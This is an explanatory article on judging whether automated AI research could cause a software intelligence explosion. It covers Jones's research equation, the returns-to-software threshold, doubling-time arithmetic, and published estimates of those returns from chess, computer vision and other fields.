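# How to judge whether automated AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion

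## What a software intelligence explosion is and what has to be judged

A software intelligence explosion (SIE) is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, raised this possibility in reply to sceptics of runaway AI progress, who tend to argue that the need to manufacture better chips would slow it down. Better software runs on the chips a company already owns, so a feedback loop that worked through software alone would avoid that delay. It would also weaken most proposals for governing AI, which rely on tracking and limiting hardware.

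Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as acceleration that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. (Their co-authors include Eth, Davidson and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.) AI progress that sped up by one percent a year without outside help would be accelerating, but it would not meet this definition. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether AI progress would accelerate and, if so, how far and how fast the acceleration would go.

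### Where AI progress comes from

AI systems improve when developers train them with more computing power ("compute") or when researchers find better software. Compute grows when companies spend more on chips and when engineers design chips that perform more operations per dollar. OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mostly through more compute. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3 as essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

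In this debate, software means nearly everything except the chips: the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, later fine-tuning, prompts, and "scaffolding", the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Human researchers now produce advances in both hardware and software, with growing help from AI. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over the software research while the hardware stayed the same.

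Software efficiency, written S, is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a level of performance and working out how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a constant standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Efficiency has grown faster for language models. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of roughly six months. This is halfway between an estimate of eight months, which leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and one of about four months, which includes some savings from cheaper hardware.

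Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S). Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of physical compute when S is 1. Over the next year, its researchers double S twice, to 4. The same chips, running for the same time, now give 100 × 4 = 400 units of effective compute, so the new model is about as good as one trained with 400 units of physical compute using the old methods. If the company has also tripled its chips, it has 300 × 4 = 1,200 units of effective compute. In a software intelligence explosion (SIE), physical compute stays at 100 and all the growth comes from S.

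Some improvements don't fit this arithmetic well. A method that reaches last year's performance with half the compute has doubled efficiency, but it is much harder to put a multiple on a method that lets a model do something no earlier model could do. Eth and Davidson count such an improvement as a doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how best to weigh the two kinds of gain, so any single figure for S depends partly on a choice about what to count.

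### The milestones

The most exact definitions of the stages leading to a software intelligence explosion are in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which also published the *AI 2027* scenario.

- An automated coder can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. The group's test is to imagine putting the system into a present-day project, removing the human coders and giving the system 5% of the project's compute. The project should then move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.
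- A superhuman AI researcher, despite the name, only has to match the best human researcher at research taste: choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It must also qualify as an automated coder. Human researchers are then obsolete, and this point is full automation of AI research.
- Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group puts the threshold at a gap above the best human that is twice as wide as the gap between the best human and the median professional.

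The first two milestones concern AI research, and the last concerns cognitive work in general. The AI Futures Project calls its translation between the two kinds of ability very rough, which affects any forecast of the time between those milestones. The group's earlier model measured takeoff from a "superhuman coder", a system as productive as a project in which every coder is as good as the best one, works 30 times faster and has 30 copies. That is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, so a takeoff measured from it starts later and looks shorter.

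Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research. With an uplift of 2, a project does a year's research in six months. Some sources report uplift for coding alone, which can be much higher than uplift for research as a whole, because a team that writes its code ten times faster still has to wait for its experiments to run.

### Speed-up and acceleration

Suppose that software efficiency doubles every six months while humans do the research, and that automation then makes research ten times faster. The next doubling takes 0.6 months, or about 18 days, but the speedup alone doesn't determine how long the doubling after that will take. The table shows three hypothetical histories, with the number of months each successive doubling takes.

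| Case | Before | Afterwards | Afterwards, if the chip stock is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 6, 6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Acceleration with fixed hardware (SIE) | 6, 6 | 0.6, 0.45, 0.34, 0.25 | 0.6, 0.45, 0.34, 0.25 |
| Acceleration from growing hardware | 6, 6 | 5, 4.2, 3.5, 2.9 | 5, 6, 7.2, 8.6 |

The one-off speed-up is not an SIE, because the rate of progress jumps once and then stays constant. It could still transform the world, since twenty doublings fit into a year at that pace, multiplying software efficiency by about a million. But an exactly constant rate is unlikely once AI does all the research, because the growing AI workforce would have to exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might deliberately keep the rate nearly constant by adding barriers when progress seems too fast and removing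 them when it seems too slow.

More plausibly, a speed-up without an SIE would fade. Eth and Davidson describe a case where the first doubling after automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this, very loosely, with the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. Software could therefore progress quickly for a year without an SIE.

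Growing hardware is the hardest case to distinguish from an SIE, because each doubling takes less time than the last. This happens only while the company keeps adding chips, and doublings take longer once it stops. An outsider who saw only the speed of progress at an AI company could not tell which was happening. The assumption of fixed hardware is meant to isolate the software loop, not to predict what companies will do. Companies would almost certainly keep buying chips after full automation, so Eth and Davidson think some kind of intelligence explosion is more likely than their analysis of software alone implies.

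### Why the answer is not obvious

Chan and colleagues estimate from the output of today's systems that automation would add the equivalent of millions of researchers. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ now.

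The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than present systems, which may well be false at first. Eth and Davidson consider early systems that need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. They guess that the doubling time would initially fall from six months to one or two, a smaller speed-up than the tenfold one in the table. But as software improves, each copy needs less computation, so the same chips can support more copies or more capable ones. At today's rate of efficiency gains, Chan and colleagues expect the automated workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

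However, ideas get harder to find because researchers take the easy improvements first. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work or wait for results they cannot speed up. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has needed more and more research effort.

A toy model from Eth and Davidson shows how a growing AI workforce interacts with ideas getting harder to find. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers take 3 months to write six papers, and four take 4.5 months to write eighteen, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Now suppose the second doubling needs only three papers. Two researchers finish in 1.5 months, and if the requirement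 keeps rising by half each time, every later doubling is faster still. In both cases ideas get harder to find and the workforce doubles each time, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

### From Good's argument to quantitative models

Alan Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959, according to a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In his best-known statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all such activities could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument gives good reason to think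 this feedback loop exists, but does not show that it would overcome diminishing returns. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated that as the central problem and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He loosely compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. Such AI might fizzle (k below one), burn steadily (k just above one) or explode (k far above one). He attributed the middle view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the future of AI in 2008. He defended the explosive view himself, partly by arguing that human evolution had not needed exponentially more selection to produce large gains in intelligence. He gave no measurement of k for AI research and presented the problem as open.

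*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasted a sudden breakthrough by a small group with continuous acceleration. Under its test, which AI Impacts has compared with economic history, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. The test concerns the world economy, so it does not settle whether software doublings would get shorter inside an AI company. Models built on effective compute came closer to answering that question. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The research group Epoch later produced a similar model, GATE. The AI Futures Project points out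 that neither Davidson nor Epoch claims to model the period after full automation well. Later work concentrates on that period. Davidson and Houlden estimated the strength of the software loop mainly from past efficiency gains, whereas the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model relies on how quickly AI research taste improves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines such explosions in theory, including how the time between rounds of research affects them.

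### The judgements, in order

1. The forecaster first fixes the terms: which milestone starts the clock, which one stops it, and what is doubling in between. Eth and Davidson track doublings of software, while the AI Futures Project tracks doublings of uplift, so their figures are not directly comparable.

2. Next comes the test for acceleration. With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, would each doubling take less time than the one before?

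3. The test needs numbers for the strength of the feedback and for the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The forecaster can take them from the historical record of software progress or from the improvement of research taste, and has to decide how much to trust each.

4. A favourable result may still fail in practice. Fixed hardware limits the number of experiments, and a frontier training run can take three months or more.

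5. Full automation will probably not arrive all at once, so the forecaster also has to work out how much AI can speed up research while some tasks still need people.

6. Only then is it possible to put a probability on a fast takeoff, meaning less than a year from automated coder to superintelligence. The answer depends on the size of the initial speed-up, the distance to superintelligence and the growth of hardware, as well as on acceleration. An SIE could run into physical limits before it reached superintelligence, and a strong burst of progress could get there without one.

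7. Last, the forecaster compares the result with what AI companies report. The AI company Anthropic put the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That figure measures how much of the work AI does, and it leaves open how much faster the research is going.

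## Testing whether each doubling comes faster than the last

Most models of a software intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones was explaining how technology keeps improving in an economy where new ideas get harder to find. For AI software, the equation becomes

dS/dt = k × S^(1 − β) × E

where S is software efficiency, dS/dt is the rate at which it rises, E is effective research effort and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how quickly further gains get harder to find as S rises. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which determines how long a doubling takes:

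growth rate of S = k × S^(−β) × E

Suppose β is 0.4 and a company keeps the same research staff, so E stays constant. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4), or 0.76, so the next doubling takes 1.32 times as long. If the first doubling took six months, the next three would take 7.9, 10.4 and 13.8 months. To keep doubling its software every six months, the company would have to increase its research effort by 32% with each doubling. Ord explains that in Jones's theory, a growing population supplied this extra effort, and that technology could not sustain even exponential growth if the population stayed constant.

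### The test

After full automation, better software itself increases research effort. The feedback exponent, m, is the number of doublings of effective effort that come from one doubling of software efficiency, so E grows as S^m. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of S = k × S^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If m is smaller, each doubling takes longer. If they are equal, the doubling time stays constant.

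With β at 0.4 and m at 0.8, each doubling of software multiplies research effort by 2^0.8, or 1.74. A factor of 1.32 would be enough to keep the growth rate constant. The extra effort raises the growth rate by about a third, so the next doubling takes 0.76 times as long.

Forecasters usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = m/β, called the returns to software research. Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, and in this example r is 2. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" if r is above 1 and "fizzle" if it is below.

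Eth and Davidson's toy model, in which AI researchers write papers, is a special case of this test. The AI workforce doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, so m is 1. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, β is about 1.58 (because 2^1.58 is about 3) and r is 0.63. If each needs 1.5 times as many, β is 0.58 and r is 1.7.

The ratio r is also roughly the number of times the rate of research effort doubles while cumulative research doubles once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) integrates the equation and finds that S^β grows in proportion to cumulative research effort, so doubling cumulative effort yields roughly 1/β doublings of software. Each of those doubles the rate of effort m times, which gives m/β, or r, doublings in total. If r = 2, automated researchers will be working at four times their earlier rate by the time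 they have doubled the total research ever done. Researchers can therefore measure r from history by counting how many times software efficiency doubled while cumulative research doubled.

### Diminishing returns to parallel researchers

Jones allowed for duplicated work among parallel researchers by raising their number to a power, λ (lambda), which is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies effective effort by 2^0.6, or about 1.52.

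In an automated company, λ becomes part of m. The simplest assumption is that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effective effort then grows as S^λ, so m equals λ and r equals λ/β, the form Epoch AI uses. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also include the computing power needed for experiments. They give labour a weight, α (alpha), relative to that computing power, so m becomes λ × α. With their central values of 0.6 and 0.5, m is only 0.3, so doubling the AI workforce speeds up research by 23%. They know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

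The penalty applies to extra copies working in parallel, but not to copies that think faster. Using the same central values, Davidson and Houlden calculate that 30 times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times faster, while researchers who each thought 30 times faster would make it 5.5 times faster. The value of m therefore depends on whether better software provides more copies or faster ones. It could also be higher if AI systems got better at choosing experiments, the kind of improvement the AI Futures Project focuses on.

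Papers define r differently, so anyone comparing them should check which definition each one uses. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines r as the whole exponent on the technology level, 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.4, that gives an r of 1.4, whereas defining r as the ratio λ/β gives 2. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but values above or below 1 are not interchangeable.

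### How much faster each doubling comes

The doubling ratio, b, is the time uplift takes to double divided by the time its previous doubling took. Once AI does all the research, uplift is the automated workforce's effective effort, E, divided by the effort the human staff would have supplied, so uplift doubles whenever E does.

1. Because E grows as S^m, effort doubles when S has risen by a factor of 2^(1/m).
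2. The growth rate of S varies as S^(m − β), so over that interval it changes by a factor of 2^((m − β)/m), which is 2^(1 − 1/r).
3. The next doubling of effort needs the same proportional rise in S. Its length changes by the inverse of that factor, so b = 2^(1/r − 1).

The AI Futures Project uses this formula to compare its two takeoff models. The table shows the results for four values of r, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

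| r | b | Length of successive doublings of uplift (months) | Total for all later and earlier doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 | 20.5 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 6, 3.8, 2.4, 1.5, 0.9 | 16.2 months |

The first five doublings take 186 months (15.5 years) at r = 0.5, but less than 17 months at r = 2.

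The totals in the last column come from a geometric series. If the first doubling takes t months, all the doublings together take

T = t + tb + tb² + tb³ + …

Multiplying the series by b gives the same series without its first term, so T − bT = t, and T = t/(1 − b). The sum is finite only if b is below 1, because otherwise the terms do not shrink. With t = 6 months and r = 2, b is 0.707 and T is 6/(1 − 0.707), or 20.5 months. If nothing intervened, uplift would pass every finite level within that time.

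When r is only slightly above 1, the acceleration is much gentler. At r = 1.2, b is 0.89 and the whole series of doublings takes 55 months. Unless ideas get easier to find, b cannot fall below 0.5, because doubling the research effort can at best halve the time the next doubling takes. At b = 0.5, the whole series takes twice as long as its first doubling. Ord describes a 1985 example in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. His simple model made no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The first doubling of computing speed took two years, the next took one year and the one after that took six months, so speed became infinite after four years.

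### Counting doublings of uplift or of software

The same history gives different doubling ratios depending on what the forecaster counts. With m at 0.8 and β at 0.4, each doubling of uplift takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, while each doubling of software efficiency (S) takes 2^(β − m), or 0.76, times as long. The ratios differ because S has to grow by a factor of 2.4 before uplift doubles, which leaves more time for growth to accelerate between doublings of uplift.

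| What is doubling | First four doublings (months) | Ratio | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 6.0, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 0.71 | 20.5 months |
| Software efficiency (S) | 5.0, 3.8, 2.8, 2.2 | 0.76 | 20.5 months |

Both rows describe the same company over the same period. Their ratios differ, but both are below 1 and both series end at the same moment. In general, the ratio for software is b^m, which is below 1 exactly when b is. The two ratios are equal only if m is 1.

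The difference is much larger when m is smaller. If m is 0.3 and β is 0.15, r is still 2 and b is still 0.71, but each software doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the whole series would take about five years, compared with 25 months when m is 0.8. So r alone determines whether progress accelerates, but calculating how quickly software doublings get shorter also requires m. Davidson and Houlden track software, so their simulations need both numbers.

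The scale on which researchers measure software also affects m and β. If they replaced S with its square, each doubling on the old scale would count as two on the new one, so m and β would both halve and their ratio would stay the same. More generally, Tadepalli points out that the level of AI technology has no natural unit, so researchers can estimate ratios such as r from data, but not the separate exponents.

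### What the test assumes

Of the test's assumptions, only fixed hardware clearly makes it conservative, because if a company keeps adding chips, its doublings can get shorter even when r is below 1.

The other assumptions mostly favour acceleration. The equation keeps m and β constant however good the software becomes, and it sets no limit on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden replace both assumptions by subtracting a fixed amount from r with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at a limit on software. Progress then stops accelerating when r falls to 1. This happens after half of the doublings needed to reach the limit if r starts at 2, and after only a sixth of them if r starts at 1.2.

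The simplest form of the test also treats research as purely cognitive labour. Epoch AI warns that this overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on experiments and better software does little to reduce the computing power they need. Davidson and Houlden's weight α partly allows for this by lowering m. But they assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so fixed computing power reduces the benefit of extra labour without ever capping it. If labour were a poorer substitute for experiments, m would fall as AI researchers became more abundant, and a test based on the starting value of m could give the wrong answer.

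### What reaching infinity means

A finite-time singularity is the point at which the equation gives an infinite value. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects AI progress to reach one. Modellers expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, much as exponential growth describes a population well until overcrowding sets in.

The equation can still be useful up to that point. In the example with r = 2, the first ten doublings take 19.8 months and raise uplift about a thousandfold. The next ten would take 19 days, and all later doublings would fit into 15 hours. If the equation failed at a thousandfold uplift, it would still have been right for all but the last three weeks before the predicted singularity. Some effect missing from the equation must therefore have taken over by the predicted date.

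Jones's equation leaves out the time it takes to complete a round of research and put its results to use, which Ord calls the generation time. The equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next, but real gains arrive in steps, for instance when a company finishes training a new model. Suppose that each step takes a month, and that AI capability doubles once in the first month, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on. The average doubling time falls towards zero, yet after a year there have been only twelve steps and a finite number of doublings (4,095). A singularity needs infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the steps would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. Progress could still accelerate dramatically before the generation time reached its minimum.

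Even a quantity that becomes infinite might describe something ordinary. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's reliability reaches 100%. That is impressive but not paradoxical. Similarly, unlimited software efficiency would not guarantee that AI could do everything. Much recent training has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even with unlimited effective compute, a system might remain poor at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

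### Sustained acceleration and divergence in finite time

Tadepalli gives two formal definitions of a software intelligence explosion, both of which hold computing power and human labour fixed. Under his main definition, each 1% improvement in technology must eventually raise technology's growth rate by at least some fixed positive percentage, so a temporary burst of acceleration doesn't qualify. If A is the level of technology and g is its growth rate, this means d ln g / d ln A must stay above some positive number as A increases. For the automated version of Jones's equation, this quantity is m − β. With the values used above it is 0.4, so a 1% improvement in software always raises the growth rate by about 0.4%.

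His alternative definition requires technology to reach infinity in finite time. He proves that the two definitions are equivalent in his own model, and the same reasoning applies to the simpler equation here. If m exceeds β, the speed of improvement grows as S raised to a power greater than 1, so the total time for all the doublings is finite. If m is at most β, S grows no faster than exponentially, so it never reaches infinity in finite time.

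Under other equations, every doubling can be faster than the last without a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example dA/dt = A log A. This could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next four take 3.5, 2.5, 1.9 and 1.6 months. The doublings keep getting shorter, but too slowly for their total length to have a limit. The growth does not meet Tadepalli's main definition either, because the proportional effect of each improvement on the growth rate falls towards zero.

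This case also shows that acceleration can depend on the scale of measurement. If researchers measured log A instead of A, they would see ordinary exponential growth, with every doubling taking the same time. Taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity, however, because when A becomes infinite, its logarithm does too. The choice of scale is a practical problem for measuring AI. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

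The distinction between endless acceleration and a true singularity matters little for forecasting a fast takeoff. Ten doublings take 20.8 months under A log A and 19.8 months under Jones's equation with r = 2. A hundred doublings take 40 months under A log A and only 20.5 under Jones's equation, but that many doublings would mean an improvement by a factor of about 10^30, far beyond the range in which anyone trusts either equation.

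## Estimating the returns from past software progress

Human researchers have been improving AI software for decades, so a forecaster can try to measure r before AI systems take over the work. The method compares how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast research input has grown. Eth and Davidson assume that the next doubling of efficiency would need the same amount of research whether humans or AI systems do it.

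They expect r to be fairly stable because many technologies have followed a similar pattern. In industries as different as shipbuilding and solar panels, each doubling of cumulative production has cut costs by a roughly constant proportion, sometimes for decades. This evidence is indirect because the pattern concerns production, not research, and much of the fall in costs may come from workers learning on the job.

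### Dividing one growth rate by the other

Suppose that research input and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates for a long time. In Jones's equation, the growth in input must then exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work, so λ times the growth rate of input equals β times the growth rate of S. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

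One example is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculates that its efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran on proposed changes grew by 23% a year. Dividing 55 by 23 gives an r of about 2.4, well above the threshold of 1. But the paper's fit of Jones's equation to the program's whole history gives an r of only 0.83.

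The simple division can be this inaccurate because research produces gains even when the amount of research is not growing. If Stockfish's developers had run the same number of tests every year, the program would still have improved, and dividing by a growth rate of zero would have given an infinite r. The method attributes to growth in input some progress that a constant input would also have produced. Erdil and colleagues show that it works best when both quantities have grown exponentially, and that it also works well if input keeps rising and λ is large enough. It can mislead when λ is small, as it is in chess. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and the division, unlike the fitted model, does not account for such rare jumps.

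### Epoch AI's estimates by field

Chess provides unusually good data. Stockfish's developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains, and they know how many the program gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues used the second relationship to convert ratings into efficiency, with a gain of about 99 points counting as a doubling of efficiency. With 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of tests, they could estimate λ and β separately, at 0.39 and 0.48.

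For four other fields of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement. They measured research input by counting the people who had published in each field, using the OpenAlex database of academic papers. They also re-estimated the returns for the whole United States economy, using total factor productivity (how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) as the measure of output.

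| Field | Growth in efficiency | r by simple division | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
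| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 1.4% a year | 0.27 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Its figure measures savings in practice data, not compute. SAT solvers work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. The standard error for the US economy assumes that research has a positive effect on productivity.

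A single growth rate cannot determine all the unknowns in Jones's equation, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference for the four fields with so little data. They started from a wide range of possible values, in which r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and then gave more weight to combinations of values that matched the observed growth. For computer vision, this narrowed the 90% interval for r to 0.82 to 2.42.

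The narrowing depends partly on the starting assumptions. The researchers chose them so that efficiency and research input would typically grow exponentially together, the case where simple division works best. They acknowledge that this choice matters a good deal. Most of the medians in these fields are close to the result of simple division. That result was almost three times too high in chess when checked against a full history, and we can't tell from a single growth rate whether the same error affects computer vision.

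The figure for SAT solvers is less reliable than its interval suggests. It combines a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data, and it takes the chess result as weak evidence against runaway progress. It still considers returns above 1 very plausible in software, since the other four medians all exceed 1. Overall, it concludes that the data are not strong evidence for a software singularity. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. Software might improve more slowly without better hardware.

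The chess estimate is also hard to apply to automated research. It measures input by the number of tests, which take computing power, so it describes the returns to experiments more than the returns to thinking. With a fixed stock of chips, a company could run more tests only by making each one use less computing power.

### Eth and Davidson's range

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the fields Epoch AI studied, because it is closest to the most advanced AI. They add that preliminary internal work at Epoch pointed to a value at least as high for large language models. Computer vision has a median above 1 but only one data point, whereas Epoch AI favours a field with hundreds of data points and a median below 1.

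As a rough check, they look at algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014, which gives an r of about 4. They advise treating this figure with great caution, and it also relies on simple division. Davidson had earlier estimated that returns to hardware research were about 7 historically and 5 for recent graphics chips, so values well above 1 would not make software unusual.

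Eth and Davidson then allow for gains that measures of training efficiency leave out. Fine-tuning, scaffolding and methods that make models run faster multiply the benefits of better training, and could as much as double r. New capabilities could plausibly double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. Past researchers also gained computing power every year, so Eth and Davidson reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with fixed hardware. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if developers can achieve a lot through prompting and scaffolding.

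### How Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2

Davidson and Houlden explicitly adjust for these considerations, one after another. They also start from computer vision data, which they call the best-quality data on the question.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | Starting value | 1.4 | One measured growth rate and a count of authors |
| Models become smarter as well as cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and human productivity studies, weighted by judgement |
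| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in experiment compute | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| No new scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times, with a judgement about why they differ |
| Returns fall before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | A measured trend and a guess about the limits of software |

**Smarter models.** The vision data measure training efficiency. If a company halves the compute needed to train a given model, the same hardware provides twice as much effective compute, which the company can use to train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as making each one that much more capable. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, while studies of how productivity varies between people suggest about 2.5. They choose 2, giving more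 weight to the experiments. With the other adjustments unchanged, 1.7 would give a final r of 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5.

**Improvements after training.** Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding also make AI more useful, and OpenAI used such techniques to create its reasoning model o1. Davidson and Houlden think that faster thinking could have a big effect, but that these techniques might soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stayed the same. They cite no measurement for the factor of 1.45. Leaving it out would reduce the final r to 0.83, so this judgement alone moves the median from below the threshold to above it.

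**Experiment compute.** In the past, researchers could run more experiments each year because their companies kept buying chips. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to allow for the loss of this growth. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs grew along with the supply of chips, so companies could never run many more experiments of that size, yet software still improved.

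They assume that labour and experiment compute have equal weight. Under their equation, a reduction of a quarter is then correct only if useful experiment compute grew a third as fast as research labour. If the two had grown equally fast, half of the past growth in research effort would have come from compute, so the right factor would be 0.5 and the final r would be 0.8.

**Hardware scale.** As chips became more plentiful, researchers could also invent algorithms that worked only at scales nobody had tried before. A company with fixed hardware would miss the easy discoveries at each new scale. Davidson and Houlden estimate the effect by comparing two studies of image recognition. OpenAI's study fixed a level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months, while Epoch's averaged over models of different sizes and found 9 months.

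This adjustment uses the most reliable numbers, but it attributes the entire difference between the studies to scale. Part of the difference could also come from the periods they covered, since OpenAI's figures ended in 2019 and Epoch's in 2022, or from their different statistical methods.

**Declining returns.** In most fields of research, returns diminish more steeply than they have in software. Davidson and Houlden expect software to become more like those fields as it approaches its limits. They assume that r falls steadily, as in their simulations, and reaches zero once software is about 10 billion times more efficient (ten factors of ten). If r starts at 1.7, each factor of ten lowers it by 0.17. At Epoch's estimate of a factor of ten every two years or so, software would improve by three factors of ten by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5.

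The distance to the limit is largely guesswork, as the paper acknowledges, and it uses a range of 6 to 16 factors of ten for the improvement remaining after full automation. With 6 remaining, r would fall to 0.85 by 2030, and with 16 it would be 1.4. If full automation came later than 2030, human researchers would have used up more of the available improvements and r would be lower.

### How firm the median is

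The upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9 and the downward ones multiply it by about 0.3. They almost cancel, so the final estimate of 1.2 is close to the original 1.4. This closeness is not independent support for either number. The same adjustments would lower the chess estimate from 0.83 to about 0.7, although the correction for hardware scale comes from image recognition and may not apply to chess.

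To allow for error, Davidson and Houlden set bounds at a third of their median of 1.2 and at three times it, or 0.4 and 3.6. They use a log-uniform distribution between these bounds, which makes r as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The probability that r exceeds 1 is then ln(3.6)/ln(9), or 58%, so they say that software progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate after full automation. If the median were 0.8 and the bounds were set the same way, the probability would be 40%.

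So changing the median by a third would change whether acceleration is more likely than not, and some individual adjustments have a larger effect than that. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. They also point out that AI systems will speed up research before they can fully automate it. These earlier systems would find many of the easy improvements, leaving lower returns for later systems.

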